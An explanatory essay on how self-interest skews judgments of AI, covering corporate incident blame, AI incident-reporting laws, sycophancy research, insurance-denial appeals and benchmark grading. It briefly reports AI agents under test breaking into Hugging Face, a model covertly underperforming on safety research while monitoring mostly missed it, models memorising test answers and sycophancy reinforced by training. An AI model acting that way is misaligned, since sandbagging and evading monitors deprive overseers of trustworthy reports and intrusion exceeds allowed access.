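Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. If so, the note's link between AI and a trend may have been wrong, and the deletion may have been an honest correction, although a correction could have kept the one incident that did involve AI. In that incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon wrote that "the cause was unrelated to AI", but the tool's advice was one of the causes, along with the outdated wiki and the engineer's reliance on the advice.

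### A chatbot's promise and a robotaxi crash

Air Canada tried to shift responsibility for a wrong answer onto its chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets and applied after the trip, and the airline refused.

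Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page.

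The tribunal rejected both arguments. It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including about 651 in damages.

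Air Canada does not sell chatbots, so it lost little by blaming one. Amazon blamed a person because it had a product to protect. Each company chose the explanation that suited its interests, so self-serving attribution is easier to recognize by asking what a company would lose under each explanation than by looking at whether it blames people or machines.

In the case of Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors, the problem was an omission. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

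Cruise emphasized the human driver in its early accounts and left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video the day after the crash, but connection problems interfered and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators.

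California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for its incomplete reports. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000.

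Cruise truthfully said that the human driver had hit the pedestrian first, but it left out what its own car did next. This made a crash with two causes look as if the human driver alone had caused it. The omission came to light because the car had recorded the whole event.

### What companies must report

Several governments now require reports from AI developers. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful AI models. The European Union's AI Act has its own rules. Each law leaves important judgments to the company:

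| Law | Main requirement | What the company judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | Whether the event meets the definition, and when it "discovered" this |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Whether an incident has occurred |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year | How it explains its records to the auditor |
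| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the gravest cases | Whether the AI probably caused the harm |

A short deadline gives a company less time to settle on a flattering explanation, but also less time to find the true cause. Requiring a quick first report and a fuller one later would reduce this problem. The Illinois audits could also help, because an outside auditor may notice incidents that the developer classified as something else.

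California's definition of a critical safety incident sets a high bar. It covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
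- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says this was a mistake. The law's definition of an incident helps explain the gap. Three of its four categories require physical injury or a catastrophe. The fourth requires someone to judge whether deception showed a "materially" greater risk, and excludes tests designed to produce deception. An event can therefore be alarming, public and clearly caused by AI without being an incident under the law.

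The EU's definition is broader in some respects. A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Including indirect causes makes it harder to argue that an AI wasn't involved just because a person acted on its advice, as the Amazon engineer did. That incident would still be unlikely to count, because a few hours of disruption to online shopping is not serious harm. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

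Nobody can yet tell from official figures how fully developers comply with California's law. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymized summaries until 2027. A low number of reports in the first summary could mean that few incidents occurred, that few met the definition or that companies failed to report them.

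Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies, found that a typical reporting system in medicine missed about 94% of these reactions. Much of this under-reporting can happen without self-interest, because doctors are busy and unsure whether a drug caused a symptom. AI developers face the same uncertainty about causes, and they often have a commercial reason to conclude that their system was not at fault.

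Companies sometimes push for stronger rules. In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Some developers also publish unfavorable test results about their own models. A company may sincerely want better rules and also benefit if they bind its competitors or improve its reputation after an embarrassing event.

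In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom, alarmed by the incidents with AI agents, ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, his office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### The employees who know what happened

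A company can report an incident only if someone inside it raises it, and outsiders can learn of an unreported one only if someone tells them. SB 53 forbids retaliation against some employees who disclose serious dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law as passed protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who sees one may have to rely on other laws.

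In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

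The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

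Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important, and the company may enforce it more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Both sides have reputations to protect, so self-serving attribution could affect either account. The messages to METR and a record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that did not harm it would be much better evidence than the public statements.

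The dispute also shows a gap in SB 53, which protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to private evaluators such as METR. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator may say less, even if OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals were sound.

### Reasons to blame AI too readily

Other people benefit when an AI gets the blame. Someone who was harmed may have a better chance of compensation from a wealthy AI developer than from the person who used its product. Competitors benefit when a rival's system looks unreliable, and critics of AI get an example that supports their warnings. Journalists can expect more readers for a story about a rogue AI agent than for one about access settings.

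Employees who leak information can also have mixed motives. Gizmodo reports that Amazon pushed staff to use Kiro over outside tools, and that engineers would apparently have preferred tools such as Claude. Engineers who resented Kiro may have been quicker to blame it for the December outage, but they were also among the few people who could know what had happened. Amazon says that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims about the retail outages.

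Accusing an AI's developer may help a claimant by making the user's part in the harm seem smaller. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to their story, participants considered it an important cause despite its distance from the harm. They then assigned a smaller causal role to the user, but not to the AI.

Exaggeration by critics doesn't correct for omissions by companies, because the two usually concern different events. Companies can most easily leave out incidents that nobody else saw, while critics mostly have to rely on public ones. If AI caused 100 incidents in a year, companies kept 40 of them quiet, and critics wrongly blamed AI for 40 other events, a public database would contain the correct number of incidents, but 40 of its entries would be false and 40 real incidents would be missing. An engineer who used it to find out which systems fail, and why, would often fix the wrong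 thing.

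## What can ratings, appeals and published tests show about an AI's reliability?

People who don't trust incident reports can look at how highly users rate an AI, how often appeals overturn its decisions and how well it scores on published tests. These figures all depend on which outputs people choose to question, and people mostly question the ones they dislike. A high rating may mean the AI agrees with its users, and a high rate of successful appeals may mean that people with strong cases are the ones who appeal.

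### Ratings and agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models thousands of messages in which people described something they had done or were thinking of doing. The models approved of these actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Some messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that they had, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and others in the study, so these rates may not describe current systems.

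The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers set up the AI to take the participant's side in some conversations and not in others.

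After the live chat, people whose AI had sided with them were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, where people were 43% to 62% more convinced that they were right and 21% to 28% less willing to make repairs. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a critical reply from the AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an approving one.

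Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies as higher in quality. The difference was 9% in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, which covered two of the experiments, and the published range, which includes the third, is 9% to 15%. Participants also trusted the approving AI more, by 6% to 9% on most measures, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. In one experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply. They rated it more highly than those who believed an AI had written it, but approval swayed both groups equally. This fits the earlier evidence that people react similarly to favorable verdicts from humans and machines.

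These ratings don't isolate motivated trust. Someone who sincerely believes they behaved well has a reason to think less of an advisor who disagrees, and nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts. The experiments also compared approval only with disapproval, leaving out neutral replies because readers tended to take them as approval. The 9% could therefore reflect lower ratings for criticism as much as higher ratings for flattery.

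For anyone who uses ratings to judge an AI, however, the cause hardly matters. Suppose people bring their opinions about a medical question to a chatbot, and 30% of those opinions are wrong. Users click "thumbs up" 90% of the time when the chatbot agrees with them and 60% of the time when it disagrees. A chatbot that is always right will agree with 70% of users, and its approval rate will be:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81

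A chatbot that agrees with everyone will get 90%, although it is wrong 30% of the time. More ratings would make both figures more precise but wouldn't change their order.

Ratings can also change the AI itself. In a common training method, a developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

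P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The developer then trains the AI to produce answers with high scores. Suppose an honest answer deserves a score 0.4 higher than a flattering one, but raters' preference for agreement adds 0.6 to the flattering answer. The flattering answer then scores 0.2 higher, and people choose it 55% of the time. Training can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency, because flattery scores higher in every such case, not just in 55% of them. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its earlier behavior, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

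Cheng and colleagues think that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more eager to please. They found that user ratings contain the bias that such training would pick up, but they didn't test its effect by training models on the ratings. They also point out that developers have little commercial reason to remove a trait that brings users back.

### Appeals against denied care

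Appeals have a different gap, because nobody appeals a decision they like. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, shows how much appeals can miss. The case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare program. It also concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth since 2020.

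In *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the families of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and cut off care too early. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility after less than three weeks of physical therapy, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

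The plaintiffs allege that the tool has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth keeps using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Both numbers are weaker than they look. The 0.2% comes from an analysis of 2021 Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. The 90% is the share of denials that the plaintiffs believe UnitedHealth or a judge reversed on appeal. They plead it "upon information and belief", meaning they have grounds to think it is true but can't vouch for it directly.

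Even if both numbers were right, we could infer almost nothing from them about how often denials are wrong. If patients appeal 200 of 100,000 denials and win 180, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all 99,800 unappealed denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

Better figures now exist, but they narrow the range less than one might expect. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment at all Medicare Advantage insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests to enter a nursing facility at 19 insurers in June 2024. The last column gives the range from the same calculation, assuming every appeal was decided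 correctly.

| Figures | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong denials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| KFF, all types of care | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% to 97.8% |
| HHS OIG, nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17.1% to 99.1% |

The minimum share of denials that were wrong rises with the number of appeals, so the newer data show that wrong denials are common, provided that successful appeals really do correct mistakes. The maximum changes little because more than 80% of denials are still unexamined.

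An earlier federal review avoided this problem by choosing denials at random. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) reports that experts examined 250 refusals to approve treatment and 250 refusals to pay for it at 15 large insurers. They judged that 13% of the refusals to approve and 18% of the refusals to pay were errors. An error rate of 13% is serious, but far below the 80% or 90% that a reader might infer from appeals. The review covered different years and many kinds of care, so it doesn't establish how often denials of nursing care are wrong.

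The contrast makes sense if patients and doctors mostly appeal when they have a strong case. Suppose 13% of all denials were wrong in 2024 too, and successful appeals corrected 9.3% of all denials. The remaining 3.7% were wrong, but nobody appealed them. Since 88.5% of denials went unappealed, only about 1 in 24 unappealed denials would have been wrong, compared with 4 in 5 appealed ones. But some patients don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know they can, and the share of wrong denials could be much higher among them.

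A successful appeal doesn't always mean the denial was a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the patient's doctor supplied later. The insurer also decides the first appeal itself, and may approve the care because a dispute would cost more. According to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. That could reflect very poor first decisions or a policy of approving almost anyone who appeals. If an insurer predicted which patients would appeal and approved their requests at the start, appeals would become rarer, but patients who don't appeal would be no better off.

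Failed appeals are no more reliable as evidence that a denial was right. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, won an appeal to an outside reviewer on September 27, 2023, and lost one to the same organization on October 10, although she says she still couldn't walk. The statistics count her case as one successful appeal and one failed appeal.

The share of denials that are wrong also doesn't show how often nH Predict is wrong. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said that the tool is a guide for planning care and that staff don't use it to decide coverage, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told employees to keep nursing stays within 1% of the tool's prediction and disciplined those who didn't. If that is true, the tool decided coverage in practice.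 HHS OIG found that insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed nursing-facility denials, but its published figures don't separate decisions that relied on the tool from those that didn't.

The court has not yet ruled on any of this. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class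 action. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request certification. The case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

The internal records could be much more informative than the appeals because they might show how the tool's predictions compared with the time patients needed, including patients who never complained and those whose care UnitedHealth paid for in full.

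### Rechecking only the failures

Published tests are scored against a fixed answer key, which makes them look more objective than ratings or appeals. But answer keys contain mistakes, and people look for them mainly when they are disappointed by a score.

Medical researchers met this problem in the 1990s, when they compared new DNA-based tests for chlamydia with the older method of growing the bacteria in a laboratory, which missed some infections. They ran a further test only when the two methods disagreed, and assumed that both were right when they agreed. In 1996, the statistician Alula Hadgu objected in *The Lancet* that this procedure, known as discrepant analysis, makes a new test look better than it is. The further test can reclassify the new test's apparent errors as correct results, but researchers don't check whether any of its apparently correct results are errors.

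An AI test works the same way if the answer key takes the place of the older method. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the key marks 75 answers right. Six of the 25 answers marked wrong are really right, and 4 of the 75 marked right are really wrong. The score then depends on who does the rechecking:

| Answers rechecked | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75 |
| Only those marked wrong | 75 + 6 = 81 |
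| Only those marked right | 75 − 4 = 71 |
| All | 75 + 6 − 4 = 77 |

A developer who wants a high score and a critic who wants a low one can end up with scores 10 points apart even if all their corrections are right. The developer's corrections also make the score less accurate, moving it from 75, which is 2 points below the true score, to 81, which is 4 points above it. If the developer then compares the 81 with a rival's unrevised 75, two equally good models will seem to differ by 6 points.

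As with the loan approvals, a small random sample may miss the errors. If the developer examined 25 of the 75 passes, there would be a 19% chance of finding none of the 4 wrong ones.

#### SWE-bench Verified

For about two years, AI developers measured progress in programming with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI prepared this set in 2024 from an older, larger one, partly to remove tests that rejected correct solutions.

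By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description never mentioned that name, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it had picked another name.

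OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, which is 59.4% of those problems and 16% of the full set. It chose the 138 because they were hard to pass, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362. The audit mostly found tests that were too strict. Tests that are too lenient, which accept changes that don't work, would show up mainly among problems that models had passed, and OpenAI reports no similar review of those.

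OpenAI did question the passes in another way, though, after noticing that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about every problem in the set, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. A model that has memorized an answer can pass without the skill that the test is supposed to measure.

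The strict tests made scores too low and the memorized answers made them too high, but OpenAI didn't calculate which effect was larger. It also didn't add points to its own scores for the faulty problems. It stopped reporting results on the test and recommended that other developers do the same. The audit wasn't purely self-serving, because its evidence of memorization cast doubt on OpenAI's own past results, though a company whose scores have stalled may be glad to retire a test.

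#### TheoPhysEval

A newer physics test also needed corrections to its answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from experts, who would typically need about a day or less for each. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web, got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

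After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers also found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use. The researchers widened the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen. This kind of correction can only raise a score, but it had very little effect on the best result, which would still be at least 47 out of 48 (98%) without those two questions.

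False passes are also much less likely here than in a programming test. The answers are long numbers or sequences that nobody could guess, so an agent could get credit for a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the expert who wrote the key. That would be very unlikely if the two had worked independently. But Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some experts used AI tools to help solve their problems, and an AI could have led both the expert and the agent to the same error. If the researchers wanted to recheck some passes, it would make sense to start with those problems.

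The experts who wrote the answer key also had little reason to favor the agent. They were accepting an unwelcome verdict when they admitted that an AI had found mistakes in their solutions, so their corrections are more convincing than a developer's corrections to its own agent's score.

Physics tests in general have needed similar corrections. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) reports that expert regrading exposed broken evaluations, and that the best models have come close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks. Such a conclusion is strongest when the experts recheck answers marked correct as carefully as those marked wrong.

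### Choosing which results to publish

Even a perfectly graded test can mislead if a developer takes it many times and publishes the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, raised this problem with Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models based on users' votes for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The researchers found that some large developers could test many versions of a model privately and release only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched its Llama 4 models.

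A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score can gain an advantage by chance alone. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but each measured score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will typically be about 20 points too high, while a developer who tests only one version can expect no such advantage.

The website's operators replied that every developer is welcome to submit models, and that it isn't unfair if one submits more than another. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models the public can't use, and they disputed some of the paper's figures. Their defense has some merit, because new votes on the released model will gradually remove the part of its score that came from luck. But new votes won't remove the advantage of having picked the version voters enjoy most, and voters may enjoy agreement.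 An experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation initially ranked near the top, while the version the public could download ranked far lower.

Several of the critics also had an interest in the outcome, because they worked at Cohere, a smaller AI developer whose models compete in the same ranking. This is a good reason to check their calculations, but it doesn't change the number of versions that Meta tested.

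Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes comparisons of its safety record with that of human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. By Waymo's estimate, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have been.

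Waymo can't easily choose which crashes to count, because US rules require it to report them to the federal government and outsiders can compare the totals. It has more freedom in deciding what counts as a comparable human crash rate. Human drivers never report many of their minor crashes, so an analyst has to estimate how many are missing and match the human figures to the streets where Waymo operates. An assumption that favors Waymo at either step would make its cars look safer than they are. But the 82% difference is large enough that if Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate by half, its cars would still have 73% fewer injury crashes.

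Insurance claims offer a partly independent check, since the people who file them have good reason to report a crash. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering Waymo's first 25.3 million driverless miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it isn't a fully outside audit, but the claims came from a source the company doesn't control.

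### When developers publish bad news

Developers sometimes publish unfavorable findings about their own systems. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when it described the work as improving AI capabilities. OpenAI also reported that its monitoring had mostly missed the behavior and that it had not found the exact cause.

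Two months earlier, OpenAI had shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Bad news is strong evidence when it comes from a source that would have preferred good news. In the insurance example, the biased source's occasional "invalid" was conclusive for this reason. Shelving a model is especially persuasive because it costs the developer money. Publishing a critical report costs less and can improve a company's reputation for honesty, but a developer that wanted only praise would be unlikely to volunteer that its monitoring had failed.

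These disclosures are much weaker evidence about what else a company knows. Suppose a developer runs 100 safety tests, of which 60 go well and 40 go badly, and publishes all the good results and half of the bad ones. The public sees 60 good results and 20 bad ones and concludes that 75% of the tests went well, when only 60% did. The 20 bad results are genuine, and publishing them makes the developer look candid. Readers can't work out the true rate without knowing how many tests the developer ran. The incident laws described earlier require reports of certain events but don't require developers to publish every unfavorable test.

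### Critics and the puzzles that had no solution

Critics of AI can be just as selective. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models did well on easy versions, but beyond a certain difficulty their accuracy fell to zero. Many skeptics welcomed the paper as proof that such models don't really reason.

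One puzzle, Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. In another puzzle, several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen, soon circulated among people who thought more highly of AI. Lawsen pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, so the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to do something impossible. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the models' output limits. Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke, written with the help of an AI, and that it contained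 mistakes. By then, many readers had accepted it as readily as others had accepted the original paper.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a follow-up study from July 2025, tested the claims of both AI's critics and its defenders. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only river puzzles that had a solution, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs, so the critics had been wrong about that puzzle. But models still struggled with Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, where a full answer is short enough to write out, so a lack of space did not explain every failure on that puzzle, contrary to the defenders' claim.

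Lawsen rechecked only the failures, which would normally bias the score. This did little harm because a computer program can verify every move in a puzzle, so a wrong solution has almost no chance of passing. The same procedure can be unfair in a programming test with lenient checks, where a wrong solution can pass and never be rechecked.

The Apple paper tested models from early 2025. A critic who still cites it as evidence about AI reasoning in general should also account for newer results, such as the 49 correct physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval*. An enthusiast who cites those calculations should mention that, according to Chandra and colleagues, AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, and that choosing questions is a separate skill from calculating answers.

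## What makes people judge favorable and unfavorable AI outputs by the same standard?

People come closest to judging welcome and unwelcome AI outputs by the same standard when they have to think of reasons they might be wrong, or when someone has set rules in advance for accepting and checking outputs. Telling people more about an AI or warning them about their own bias has done little to help. Most of the evidence comes from legal disputes and scientific research, and researchers have rarely tested these remedies on people with a stake in an AI's conclusions.

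### More information about the AI

Leib and colleagues found that disclosing that advice came from an AI, as governments and researchers widely recommend, did not change its effect on honesty. Explaining how a system works hasn't helped much either. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, half of the workers read that the organization published many details of its algorithm, such as the features it used, and half read that it published nothing. This did not significantly change how fair they considered the algorithm (−0.15 points on the seven-point scale) or soften their reaction to failing (0.11 points, 95% interval about −0.33 to 0.55). The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but not one large enough to cancel the one-point drop that failing caused.

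Openness made the reaction to unequal error rates worse by 0.49 points (0.05 to 0.93), but this may be a chance result because Wang and colleagues tested ten such combinations. The workers also read only that the details existed and never saw them, so the experiment provides little evidence about detailed explanations.

Explanations probably still backfire at times. In Kunda's account, people need a justification to believe what they want to believe, and each detail in an explanation could supply one. Suppose each published detail about a lending system has a 10% chance of giving a rejected applicant a plausible objection. With 20 independent details, the chance of finding at least one objection is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. An approved applicant could find the same objections but has no reason to look for them.

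Information seems to help more when it bears directly on the question and leaves little to argue about, like the scores that changed the minds of Zhang and Rand's participants. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) describes an experiment in Mexico City's labor court that gave parties in randomly selected cases predictions of how their case would end, along with conciliation services. The settlement rate nearly doubled, but only when the plaintiff was there to hear the information. The increase doesn't prove that people became less biased, because some plaintiffs may not have known what to expect. But the result suggests that giving accurate information to a representative isn't enough.

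### Thinking about the opposite result

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) looked for a way to reduce the bias found in the 1979 death penalty experiment. *Considering the opposite* reports their two experiments, one on how people take in evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers asked some participants to consider the opposite possibility, for example by imagining that the same study had produced the opposite result. This corrected the bias, but telling people to weigh the evidence impartially did not.

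Most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do, whereas considering the opposite is a specific task. The construction manager could ask, "If this system had used the same data to predict that the school would finish on time, would I still say it doesn't understand construction?"

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tried a similar exercise on people with something to gain in *Creating Convergence* (1997). They paired 98 business students to negotiate over a motorcycle accident, with one student in each pair as the plaintiff, claiming $100,000, and the other as the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded. They had 30 minutes to settle and lost money for every five minutes of delay. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied. The outcome counted toward their grades, and accurate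 guesses earned a reward.

Students in about half of the pairs listed the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and their legal costs were about half as high. The gap between the two sides' guesses shrank from $21,783 to $4,676. These estimates are rough because there were only 49 pairs, and the true remaining gap could be as large as $16,600.

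In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues found that just telling people about the bias did not change their guesses or how often they settled. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, repeated the exercise with 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for the plaintiff or the defendant in a version of the case with figures 50% higher. The researchers also asked the students what settlement they would personally consider fair. The table shows how much higher the answers were on the plaintiff's side than on the defendant's.

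| What participants estimated | Without the exercise | After listing weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's award (Babcock and colleagues) | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Judge's award (Stark and Milyavsky) | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement (Stark and Milyavsky) | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The exercise eliminated the law students' bias about what the judge would do (the −$3,065 is not significantly different from zero) but hardly affected their opinion of what was fair. If the same holds for AI, a rejected loan applicant who lists the weak points in their application might estimate more accurately how often the system is right but still call it unfair.

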